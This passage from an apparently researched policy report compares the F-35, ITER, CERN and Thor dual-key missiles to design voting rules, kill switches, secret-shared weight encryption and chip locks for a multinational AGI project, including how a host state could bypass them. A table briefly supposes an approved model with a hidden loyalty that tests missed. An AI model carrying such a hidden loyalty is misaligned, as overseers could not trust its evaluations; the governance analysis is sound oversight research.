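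The dispute is not over. In July 2026, President Trump said he would lift the sanctions that the United States had imposed on Turkey in 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get F-35s. Two members of his cabinet must first verify the S-400 transfer, and Russia says that Turkey needs its approval to pass the system to another country. Congress has also limited the transfer of F-35s by law. JINSA, an American institute that opposes the sale, argues that Trump can't legally hand over any jets while the S-400 is in Turkey.

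Turkey now wants at least 40 aircraft. Satam (2026), in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*, reports that it might rejoin the programme, but buying aircraft alone would not restore its board seat or its factories' contracts.

### The kill switch and the spare parts

Turkey lost aircraft it had not yet taken home. In 2025 and 2026, governments that already had F-35s, or had ordered them, began to ask whether Washington could disable their aircraft. In March 2025, Canada's prime minister ordered a review of his country's F-35 purchase, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. In January 2026, Trump demanded Greenland, a Danish territory, and threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Six of the eight were F-35 customers, according to FlightGlobal's *The last globalized fighter*.

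Some officials and analysts suspected a "kill switch", a hidden mechanism that would let the United States shut down a jet remotely. By February 2026 nobody had produced evidence of one, and analysts and defence officials had rejected the idea. Outsiders can't easily check, because only governments can buy the aircraft and independent security researchers have no access to it.

Foreign air forces depend on ALIS, an American-controlled computer network, to manage spare parts, software updates and mission planning for their F-35s. A system called ODIN is due to replace it. Before a flight, crews load data files with details of enemy air defences and other intelligence, and afterwards they transfer the aircraft's data to ALIS. If Washington cut off this support, the jets could still fly at first but would gradually become less effective and eventually stop flying.

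The system has little slack even when everyone cooperates. GAO found that only 25% of the fleet could perform all its missions in fiscal year 2025 (Scanlon, 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*).

The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, claimed in February 2026 that users could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone to get around the manufacturer's software restrictions, but he gave no details. Thubron, in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, found little support for the claim. The aircraft's software reportedly has more than eight million lines of code, and tampering with it would probably end a country's access to future upgrades. Tuinman also argued that the Americans depend on parts from the British company Rolls-Royce. That gives Britain leverage against an American threat, but the Dutch could use it only if Britain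 was willing to help them.

FlightGlobal calls a new joint programme on this scale "all but inconceivable" today. The next American fighter, the F-47, has no foreign partners, partly because the United States wants to move faster and protect its technology. An American government could give the same reasons for refusing to share an AGI project.

### Three clauses for an AGI agreement

A board seat gave F-35 partners a say over orders and schedules, but it didn't guarantee them continued access, protect them from expulsion or enable them to run the system alone. An AGI agreement would need a separate clause for each of these rights. The numbers below are only illustrations.

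| Right | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Continued access | The host state grants every member a standing export licence for the project's models. In an emergency it may suspend a member's access for 14 days. Access then resumes unless two-thirds of the other members vote to extend the suspension. |
| Limits on expulsion | Members may expel a member only for a serious breach that an independent panel has confirmed, and only if two-thirds of the other members agree. The expelled member keeps its access to existing models for a year and recovers its unspent contributions. |
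| Independent operation | Each member may run the project's latest model in its own territory. It receives the software, spare chips and training it needs to do so for a year without outside help, and it tests this ability annually. |

The access clause would be weak if the rest of the agreement left transfers to national law, as the F-35 memorandum did. Congress would have to write the standing licence into American law, and a later Congress could repeal it. Partners could reduce that risk by keeping working copies of the model in their own countries, so that their hospitals and ministries would not immediately lose access to it if the licence ended.

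Expelling a partner should be a reserved decision. MacAskill's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" lists the exclusion of a would-be member as a major decision but doesn't mention the expulsion of an existing one. Expulsion might count as enforcement, which the draft also lists. If the board treated it as an ordinary decision, the United States could use its 52% of the votes to expel any partner.

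A vote might not have kept Turkey in the programme, since the other partners went on to sign the new memorandum. But Washington would have had to convince them first, and they could have insisted on the technical study that Turkey wanted. Partners in an AGI project also need some power to expel a member, because one that leaks model weights could endanger all the others.

The expulsion clause would also need to stop members from cancelling the agreement and signing a new one without the unwanted partner. One way is for members to own the weights and data centres jointly through the project, and to forbid departing members from taking them into a successor project. The United States could still leave, but it would have to give up those assets or buy out the other members.

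The right to independent operation would be the hardest to obtain, because the lead state would have to place its most valuable secrets within its partners' reach. It might agree to a locked copy that a partner could run but not inspect or change. The copy would go out of date much faster than a fighter does. If free models stay only months behind the best closed ones, as Abecassis and colleagues estimated, a partner cut off from updates could within a year be no better off than a country using free models. The clause would therefore have to cover both the copy a partner already has and each new version as soon as the project starts using it.

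## ITER and CERN: unanimity, delegation and delay

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is due to start research about 18 years later than its founders planned. Its seven members must agree unanimously on many questions, so the delay could be a warning against giving partner states vetoes in an AGI project. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, can decide most questions by majority vote. Comparing the two helps show how much of ITER's delay could be due to its voting rules.

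### Nine votes for seven members

ITER's members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the treaty in November 2006. Europe hosts the reactor and pays 5/11 (about 45%) of the construction costs, and the other six members pay 1/11 (about 9%) each.

These percentages are only shares of the cost, although Forethought treats them as voting weights. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) sets out draft voting rules for the ITER Council, which represents all seven members. Under these rules, Europe has three votes during construction and every other member has one. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs six of the nine votes.

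Europe therefore needs three other members to pass an ordinary decision and one to block it. If votes had matched payments, with the same two-thirds threshold, Europe could have blocked every decision alone. To give its partners similar protection, the lead state in an AGI project would have to accept a much smaller share of the votes than of the costs.

Once the reactor is running, Europe will have six of 20 votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the other four members two each. A decision will need 11 votes from at least four members. Europe, Japan and the United States will have 12 votes between them but will still need a fourth member to agree.

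### What every member must approve

The treaty, printed as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), divides the main decisions as follows:

| All members must agree | Weighted vote if consensus fails | The Director-General decides |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget, and changes to how members share costs | Annual budget, within the agreed total | Daily management |
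| Appointing or replacing the Director-General | Senior appointments that the Director-General proposes | Other appointments |
| Main management structure and number of staff | Yearly updates to the project plan | How to meet safety rules |
| New members, and amendments to recommend to governments | Additional technical documents | Whether completed work is acceptable |

Using powers that the ITER treaty does not list also seems to require unanimity, whereas MacAskill's draft treaty leaves most decisions to a simple majority. Europe can also veto decisions related to French safety, licensing and environmental law.

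The Council normally meets twice a year, but the draft rules let its chair seek a decision in writing within 30 days. If the decision doesn't require unanimity, a member that has received the proposal and doesn't reply counts as agreeing. If it does, every member must reply yes. A government can therefore delay a new management structure, but not an annual budget, by not replying. An AGI project could use the same rule with a deadline of a few days.

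### Parts from seven national agencies

ITER's members agreed to provide more than 80% of the construction resources in kind, mostly as components. Negotiators divided the components into about 90 packages. Each member's Domestic Agency orders its parts, usually from companies at home. The Director-General is responsible for the quality of the parts but does not control the agencies' contracts. The Council can move a package to another member only if the members concerned consent.

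*Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes the resulting division of work. For the divertor, which removes heat and waste from the reactor, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and supporting bodies, and Russia the domes. All of these go to China for assembly and then to France. Six of the seven members helped make the magnets, which took about 17 years.

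This arrangement has benefits for the members. The head of Russia's agency says his country will use the experience in its own fusion projects, according to the Russian trade site RusCable. The arrangement also raised worldwide production of a rare superconducting wire, from about 15 tonnes a year before ITER to 100 tonnes for ITER.

But the national agencies add another level of decision-making. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, had a board of 29 members with 70 votes between them (Fusion for Energy, 2009). In a report for the European Parliament, a consultancy called the agency's decision-making "cumbersome" and found that the agency had not been ready to operate when it became autonomous in 2007 (Research Professional News, *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report*, 2013). A change to a European part could therefore require agreement from ITER's central team, Fusion for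 Energy and a manufacturer.

Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's Director-General in 2015, wrote that an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the centre, the members and their suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros (*Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, reposted by the Polish research institute IFPiLM).

### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

Every two years, the Council must appoint an independent assessor to examine ITER's management. The 2013 team, led by the American laboratory manager William Madia, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The team called the leadership weak and criticised the lack of an up-to-date schedule. It also found that ITER's central staff did not think their own success depended on that of the national agencies. Its 11 recommendations included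 replacing the Director-General, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half.

Some of these problems came from sharing management posts among the members. The members let Japan choose the first Director-General because it had lost the contest to host the reactor, and they later let it choose the second, Motojima. Each member also supplied a deputy who ran a large department, and Bigot blamed this arrangement for some of the stalemates. Motojima said that he sometimes could not appoint the best candidates. The Council's chair, Robert Iotti, replied that Motojima could have resisted the political pressure.

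The Council had also been slow to act. A 2011 assessment had raised many of the same problems, and Madia's team told the Council to start acting like a board of directors. On 13 February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). The need for unanimity did not prevent reform once the members wanted it. They were also under pressure from a senior American senator, who was threatening to remove $150 million for ITER from the next US budget.

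In March 2015 the ITER Council appointed Bigot as Director-General and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Ivy Matt's forum summary in *New ITER director-general has a comment in Nature* reports that Bigot wanted a stronger central organisation and a discretionary fund that every member would pay into. A Director-General could use such a fund to pay for an urgent design change without first negotiating which member should bear the cost.

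ITER's members still bargain over management posts. In December 2026 the head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute said there was an agreement for Russians to take several of them, according to the Russian news agency Prime.

### From 2016 to 2034

ITER's expected start has moved repeatedly:

| Date of plan | Expected start |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 |
| 2008 | 2019 |
| 2016 | 2025 |
| 2024 | 2034 |

The last change delayed operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs for its main experiments, by only four years, from 2035 to 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The delay to the start looks larger because the 2016 plan would have started with a brief first test, while the 2024 plan, called Baseline 2024, starts with a longer research phase.

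In 2006 the members expected construction to cost €5 billion, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that the latest delay alone added about that much. TecnoAndroid's *ITER, magnete da 330 tonnellate supera il test a -269 gradi*, an article on a small technology site, puts the total above €22 billion. Any total is uncertain because each member calculates the cost of its own parts in its own currency. In 2014, American estimates for the US share alone ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion.

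Managers submitted Baseline 2024 to the Council in June 2024. That November the Council endorsed the overall approach but asked for lower risks and costs (ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council* (2024)). By late 2025 it had indicated overall approval of the schedule but had approved costs only through 2028, subject to agreement from national governments. Work continued in the meantime. According to Barabaschi, now Director-General, ITER did everything it had planned for 2024 and 2025 and spent less than expected.

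In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). This is progress, but ITER wrote the current schedule in 2024, after failing to meet several earlier ones.

### How CERN decides

Each CERN member state has one vote on its Council, however much it pays. Forethought notes that outside observers had pushed for weighted votes. The Council aims for consensus but can decide most matters by simple majority. CERN's 1953 Convention requires a two-thirds majority to adopt the budget and to appoint or dismiss the Director-General, and unanimity to admit new members. The Council sets policy, approves research programmes and oversees spending. Within those limits, the Director-General runs the laboratory and does not take instructions from individual governments.

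CERN's members disagreed over the cost of its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states supported building it, but Germany and the United Kingdom withheld their support. The 17 made up well over two-thirds of the members, but they did not force the decision through. The Council approved the project in December, after six months of negotiation brought extra money from the host countries, France and Switzerland.

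The majority rule did not remove the influence of members whose money CERN needed. An American-led AGI project would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the lead state could threaten to withhold funds even if the treaty gave it no veto. A formal right to block decisions matters more to small partners, which have less money to withhold.

The LHC first circulated a beam in September 2008, almost 14 years after its approval. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged it, and repairs took more than a year, a kind of delay that majority voting could not prevent.

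### What slowed ITER

Technical problems caused much of the latest delay. In late 2021, tests found leaks in a thermal shield, part of the insulation around the reactor's core. Welding and bending, together with chlorine left over from silver plating, had cracked the cooling pipes, and workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of them. Some sections of the reactor's vessel also had edges that were the wrong shape for welding, which according to 24tv.ua took three years to repair. A single government or company could have made the same mistakes. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reports that managers had already warned in 2020 that the 2025 start date was unachievable, so these faults do not explain the whole delay.

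In-kind supply probably made technical problems slower and more expensive to solve, because central managers could not simply give a supplier new instructions. South Korea and Europe, for example, made sections of the vessel that had to fit together. But it is hard to tell how much of the delay and expense came from this arrangement rather than from weak management, since better managers might have dealt with the agencies sooner.

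There is less evidence against unanimity. The treaty required it for the same decisions in 2013, when ITER was falling behind schedule, and in 2025, when the project was meeting its new schedule. The sources on ITER's delays describe no case in which one member's veto stopped construction. Unanimity may have done harm indirectly, by letting members protect a top-heavy management structure or by making the Council reluctant to confront a failing Director-General.

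The clearest deadlock happened before ITER had any voting rules. By December 2003 negotiators could not choose between a French and a Japanese site, and they did not agree until June 2005. In return for giving up the reactor, Japan received extra manufacturing contracts, money for joint research in Japan, and a promise that Europe would support its candidate for Director-General. A voting rule would not have helped, because no state had to join.

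CERN and ITER are too different for a comparison to measure the effect of voting rules. CERN had forty years of experience when it approved the LHC and could reuse an existing tunnel, while ITER had to create an organisation and a new kind of machine at the same time. Neither laboratory was racing a close rival. But the two cases show that majority voting doesn't guarantee speed, and that a project can work efficiently for at least a few years even when many decisions require unanimity.

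### Spreading data centres and contracts

MacAskill proposes splitting an AGI project's chips among the founding countries. Judging by ITER, this need not cause long delays if each country hosts complete data centres that follow a common design. It would be riskier for one country to supply the cooling, another the network and a third the control software, because a late or faulty part could then delay every site.

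Spare capacity would help too. Suppose a training run needs five data centres, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time. If the delays are independent, there is a 59% chance that all five will be ready. With a sixth site of the same design, the chance that at least five are ready rises to 89%. This would not have worked for ITER, because its reactor needs all nine sections of the vessel.

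Contracts should preferably be awarded centrally as well. Members could pay cash into one budget, and the manager could choose suppliers and change their orders. Members would still want work for their companies, and Intelsat's rule of spreading contracts only among comparable bids offers a compromise. A reserve fund would let the manager fix small problems without asking members for more money.

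The disadvantage of paying only in cash is that it makes a partner easier to replace. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia remains in ITER despite EU sanctions and the many ties the EU has cut since the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2026 a Russian institute announced an agreement to send specialists to France to get its electrical equipment working, which should take until 2031. The institute said sanctions had made the negotiations long and difficult. The parts Russia supplied probably help protect its membership, but they also make the project depend on visits by Russian engineers.

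Hosting a data centre would give a partner in an AGI project less of this protection, since the project could continue elsewhere. The founders should also choose the sites before they sign the treaty, while a partner that dislikes the choice can still decline to join.

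## Dual-key missiles and proposed locks on AI chips and model weights

A vote protects partner states only if the lead state accepts the result. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain had a stronger safeguard over the American-built Thor missiles it hosted, because nobody could launch one without a British key. Some proposals for an AGI project would similarly lock the chips and model weights, so that American officials who ignored the treaty would still need partners' help to run a model. But British crews operated the Thors on British soil, whereas half of the project's chips would be in the United States.

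### Thor: two keys for sixty missiles

The Thor missile carried a nuclear warhead and had a range of 1,500 miles, so it could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from America. Under the agreement, published as the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned the missiles and was responsible for the crews. The United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads, and a launch needed a joint decision. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, stressed to Parliament that the two governments, not their military commanders, would make this decision (Hansard, 1958).

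*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how launch orders for the dual-key missiles travelled to each squadron through separate British and American chains of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike by telling its own officer not to turn the key.

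The British veto was harder to override than the American one. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault, but crews kept looking for ways around the keys, and one officer called this "a game we all played". The United States never fitted the Thors with the coded locks it used on other nuclear weapons. Twigge and Scott think that British crews might have been able to arm a missile alone, but that the one American involved in a launch could hardly have overridden the British.

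The need for speed also weakened the American safeguard. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, but it would then have taken 24 hours to make a missile ready, or 57 hours if all the warheads were at one central base. With the warhead attached, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two sides decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was told in a message that American "custody" then amounted to holding one of two keys. An AGI project would face similar pressure to leave its model unlocked, because staff would want to use it all day.

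The British key also had no effect on the rest of the American arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Britain had 59 Thors ready to launch at 15 minutes' notice, while the United States had about 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union. President Kennedy promised to telephone Prime Minister Harold Macmillan before doing anything drastic. Sir Harold Caccia, the top official at the Foreign Office, warned that this promise did not mean Britain would be consulted, and that Kennedy would probably call too late for Britain to change his mind. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors if that would help the Soviet Union save face, but Kennedy showed no interest.

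The arrangement also depended on American support. In May 1962 the United States told Britain it would stop maintaining the missiles after October 1964, and Britain retired the last of them in August 1963.

### Joint decisions without a second key

The dual-key Thor missiles were an exception, as Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher explained in a letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. For other American nuclear weapons on its soil, the British government relied on a promise. A 1952 communiqué, quoted in Hansard's *Cruise missiles*, made the use of American bases in an emergency "a matter for joint decision". *A matter of joint decision* covers the consultation procedure that the two governments agreed on in 1958.

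Britain could have had a second key for the American cruise missiles due in 1983, but rejected it in December 1979, according to Hansard (1983). The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told Parliament that a country had to own and operate a weapon to have a dual key, which for 160 missiles would cost Britain about £1 billion over ten years. In another exchange in Hansard's *Cruise missiles*, his critics replied that the public had trusted the Thor arrangement because of its second key. If Heseltine's argument applies to AI, partners that want a lock may have to buy and run some of the data centres themselves.

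In the same exchange, Heseltine said that the missiles could not leave their bases without the prime minister's agreement. A few weeks later, ministers secretly approved an exception, according to the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983). If the missiles' survival depended on it, NATO's commander in Europe could disperse them without asking. Ministers treated this as the prime minister's advance consent. A broad emergency clause in an AGI treaty could weaken partners' votes in the same way, so the clause should define emergencies narrowly, and any powers it grants should expire within days.

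Heseltine also proposed a cheap substitute for a lock. The British officer accompanying the missiles and the police at the bases would have orders to report any dispersal immediately, so that the government could try to get the dispersal order changed. Britain would not tell the Americans about these instructions. An AGI project could do this openly by placing partner staff in every data centre with a direct line to their own governments. They could report a breach within minutes, whereas Australia waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare incident. But partners would still have to persuade the lead state to stop.

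NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, set up in December 1966, lets many more countries discuss nuclear policy and plans. Every NATO member except France takes part, including those without nuclear weapons. Members can't veto an American launch, which only the US president can order. A similar group for AGI would give partners information and a chance to influence policy early on, but it would not reserve any decisions for them.

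An earlier American proposal, the Multilateral Force, would have gone further by putting mixed crews from several NATO countries on ships and submarines armed with nuclear missiles. It was a response to complaints that Europe's nuclear defence depended on the Americans. But Washington intended to keep a veto over firing, so the allies could not have used the weapons on their own. Britain opposed the plan, and it faded away in the mid-1960s. Mixed crews might be more useful in a data centre, where partners mainly want to stop misuse, because one country's staff would find it harder to copy the model weights unnoticed.

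### The locks in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's proposal includes three physical safeguards, two of them explicitly in case the United States creates AGI and then takes full control of the data centres:

- Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, in other founding countries.
- The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down.
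- If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

The draft treaty divides the compute but includes neither the kill switches nor the encryption. Partners that signed it as written would therefore have no agreed way to stop the machines on American soil.

Spreading the data centres would slow a lead state that broke the treaty but might not stop it. If the United States seized everything on its territory, it would have half of the project's chips and could add those of American companies. The other eight founders would have an average of about 6% each, and could continue the project only if they agreed to pool their chips and had a copy of the weights.

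### Splitting a key among nine founders

MacAskill suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. The weights of a large model are a very large file, so the simplest approach would be to encrypt the file with a short key and split only the key. Anyone could then store the encrypted file, but using it would require enough founders to combine their shares of the key.

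The method works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and three people each know one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six founders instead of two people, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

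Here is a small example:

1. The key is 42. (A real one would have almost 80 digits.)
2. The project picks five random numbers, here 7, 3, 5, 2 and 1, and uses them to make the curve *f(x)* = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*² + 5*x*³ + 2*x*⁴ + *x*⁵.
3. It calculates *f*(1) for the first founder, *f*(2) for the second and so on. It divides each result by 101, a prime number larger than the key, and keeps only the remainder. The nine shares are 60, 71, 24, 55, 1, 25, 29, 77 and 10.
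4. It gives each founder one share and destroys the key and the curve.
5. Later, the first six founders agree to unlock the weights. They calculate 6×60 − 15×71 + 20×24 − 15×55 + 6×1 − 1×25 = −1,069. Adding 11×101 brings this back into the range from 0 to 100 and gives 42, the key.

Any other six founders would use different multipliers and get the same answer. Five founders would learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they had, because for every possible key there is exactly one curve that fits their five shares. Three founders could lose their shares without harm, but if four did, nobody could unlock the stored weights again.

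Whoever creates the key could secretly keep a copy. To avoid this, the founders can generate their shares jointly, so that no single computer ever holds the whole key.

A six-of-nine lock also conflicts with the proposal's voting rule, which lets the United States block any major decision. Any six of the eight partners could unlock the weights without the United States, which would be unlikely to accept that. The project could instead encrypt the weights twice, give the United States one key, and split the other among the partners so that any five could rebuild it. Unlocking would require the United States and five partners, so any four partners could prevent it. This would be a dual-key system like Thor's, with the partners sharing the second key.

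### After the weights are unlocked

The weights must be in usable form on the chips whenever the model is running. Staff might use it continuously for months, and the founders could not meet to approve every request. Once the founders had first unlocked the weights, secret sharing would protect only the stored copy. American officials in control of a building could order engineers to copy the weights from the running machines, or could keep the machines running after the partners withdrew consent.

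The same problem arises earlier, during training. A new model's weights are created on the training chips, so the country hosting the run may be able to copy them before anyone locks them. Votes on deployment would come too late to prevent this.

The project could make the weights harder to copy by designing chips that decrypt them only internally and erase them if someone opens the casing. It could also divide a running model between countries, so that no single site held all of it. This would slow the model down, because data would have to travel between sites many times for each answer.

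*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. For data centres in the United States, that help would come from the American government, which the partners' locks are supposed to restrain. Good security against outsiders could therefore leave partners exposed to the host. Partners would have more control over data centres they staffed themselves, as Britain had over Thor, but also more opportunity to steal a copy of the weights.

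### Who could stop the data centres

Forethought does not specify whether each founder could use the kill switches alone or whether several would have to act together. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that in any year each of the nine founders has a 2% chance of trying to stop the project by mistake or for selfish reasons. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of trying to stop it. If they act independently, the results are:

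| Founders needed to stop the project | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | Less than 0.01% | 99.7% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 91% |
| 9 | Almost zero | 13% |

If one founder could stop everything, it could threaten to do so unless it received more chips or money. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown meant to stop its own misconduct. Requiring four to agree looks like a reasonable compromise, and the proposal's main text also lets four founders block a major decision. But the founders would not really act independently. Several might hesitate together for fear of angering Washington, or panic together because of the same false report.

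A kill switch also has to work against the host's wishes. If the switch sends a shutdown signal, the host can cut the cable or bypass the device that receives it. Bostrom's requirement for continuing approval removes the benefit of cutting the cable, because the machines would stop once approvals no longer reached them. If six of the nine founders had to keep approving, any four could stop the project by withholding approval.

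The disadvantage is that a broken connection could shut down a model that hospitals and governments depend on. If each approval lasted a week, engineers would have time to repair the connection. But a lead state that wanted to take over the project would also have a week to copy the weights or remove the control.

Because the United States might reject shared kill switches, MacAskill mentions Lukas Finnveden's alternative, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought others were breaking the agreement. Extortion would be less tempting, since a founder would have to destroy its own property to carry out a threat. But the United States could continue with its own chips, so this would protect partners much less than a switch for the whole project.

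### What chips can enforce

These designs need chips that cannot run without permission, even when the country that hosts them tries to bypass the controls. Some AI chips already on sale can encrypt the data they process and produce a signed report of the software they are running. These features help customers who don't fully trust a cloud company. It is much harder to secure chips against a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart.

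In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty whose members would still have to develop tamper-resistant controls for chips. Until those controls were ready, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Their first task would be to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Better controls would later allow a wider range of safe uses with fewer inspections. An AGI project that started soon would probably need inspectors too, so partners should secure their right to enter American data centres before relying on any lock.

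It is easier to check whether someone is secretly training a very large model outside the project. A country with 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 230 days to reach the limit of 10^27 operations in MacAskill's draft treaty. The chips alone would use some 70 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues propose looking for such clusters through supply records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Their draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which at the same speed would need about four years to reach even its lower limit of 10^24 operations.

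Tracking chips is far from foolproof, though, as the smuggling of chips into China shows. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit protects less over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

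Even a perfect record of a chip's operations might not reveal their purpose. A model could use much the same calculations to find a weakness in a hospital's software whether its user wanted to fix the weakness or exploit it. Partners concerned about military use would have to see who was using the model and what they asked it to do, and the lead state might refuse to show them.

Partners would also have to trust whoever designs the lock. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, is an American company, and the US government might order it to include a secret way around the lock. Partners could ask to examine the designs and test chips chosen at random. Countries that make the chips or chipmaking equipment might be able to insist on this before supplying the project.

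### Which decisions a lock could support

Locks would be most useful for decisions that begin with a clear physical step, such as switching on a cluster or loading a model for the first time.

| Reserved decision | What hardware might do | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Start or continue a large training run | Stop the chips when partners' approval expires | The host removes the control or uses other chips |
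| Use a model for the first time | Keep the stored weights locked until enough founders agree | Someone uses a copy made during training |
| Publish the weights | Keep the weights locked before first use | Someone leaks a running copy, which nobody can recall |
| Approve the model specification | Reject any model that the founders have not signed | An approved model has a hidden loyalty that tests missed |
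| Limit military use | Restrict which computers can run the model | A permitted computer does military work |
| Expel a member, cut funding or ban exports | Nothing | The lead state acts under its own law |

Votes on expulsion, funding and exports would therefore depend on trust or the threat of retaliation, as would control over military use, at least on computers that partners can't inspect. Partners could respond to a breach by closing their own data centres, withholding money, or stopping chip supplies while the lead state still needed them.

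A lock that the lead state could eventually break might still be worth having. If breaking it took several weeks and set off an alarm, partners would have time to respond before the lead state could use the model freely. The lead state would also find it hard to present the breach as a misunderstanding of the treaty.

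## The decisions compared one by one, and a division of authority

Applying the five questions to seven older arrangements gives this comparison:

| Case | Reserved decisions | Who had to agree | Without agreement | What made a refusal hold | Delay from seeking consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Fourteen, mostly on cost and design | The United States, plus partners with 12.5 points | For four decisions, 8.5 points were enough after 60 days | The treaty | Unknown, but Europe alone could hold up an early decision for 60 days |
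| Urenco | Ten subjects, mainly who may have the technology | All three governments | No export | The treaty, and plants on a member's own soil | About seven months over Brazil's fuel |
| Space station | Yearly plans and shared operations | All five agencies, if possible | NASA decides technical questions | Control of one's own modules | Apparently little |
| F-35 | Orders and delivery schedules | All nine members, in at least one case | National law governs transfers | Very little | None in that case |
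| ITER | Total budget, top appointments, new members | All seven members | Existing plans continue | The treaty, and parts that one member supplies | Hard to separate from weak management |
| CERN | Budget, Director-General, new members | Two-thirds of members, or all of them for a new member | More bargaining | Money a member could withhold | Six months for its largest machine |
| Thor missiles | Every launch | Both governments | No launch | A second key | Unknown, as no wartime order came |

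Refusals held best when a partner controlled something physical, such as a key, a module or a plant. The evidence on delay is the weakest, because nobody recorded how much time consent itself took and none of the seven had a rival a few weeks behind, as an AGI project might.

### Evidence from other international organisations

Seven cases are too few to show what states usually choose, but *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% took ordinary decisions by majority, 35% unanimously and 20% by weighted voting. In the paper's statistical model, a focus on security raised the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, while being a bank or fund raised the probability of weighted voting by 76 points. Blake and Payton argue that governments want a veto when their core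 interests are at stake, but that a bank needs its richest members and has to offer them more votes.

An AGI project would be a security organisation that also needs one member's money and chips, so these two tendencies would conflict. The number of founders does not settle the matter either. For an organisation with no special features, the model gives a probability of unanimity of about 50% with five founders and 25% with fifteen, and MacAskill's plan falls between them with nine.

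The data also omit special majorities, the most relevant feature here, because they record only each organisation's rule for regular business. They therefore can't show how often states combine an easy rule for most decisions with a strict one for a few, or how well this works. Forethought's informal review of individual organisations, which relied partly on conversations with language models, found that the strictest rules usually cover money, security and amendments.

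Forethought also reports a survey in which staff at international organisations thought that consensus rules made an organisation worse at solving problems and that an independent secretariat made it better. The survey doesn't prove that consensus rules make organisations less effective, because staff have an interest in their own independence and governments may insist on consensus for the hardest problems. It is still a reason to give an AGI project's managers plenty of freedom outside the reserved decisions.

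The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, combines easy and strict voting rules. Its Executive Board can approve any loan with half of the votes cast, according to Mountford's *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund* (2008). Decisions outside ordinary business need 70% or 85% of all votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists 70% for suspending a member's voting rights and 85% for selling gold or changing members' quotas. Expelling a member takes 85% of the votes and a majority of the governors, and amending the Articles of Agreement takes 85% of the votes and three-fifths of the members.

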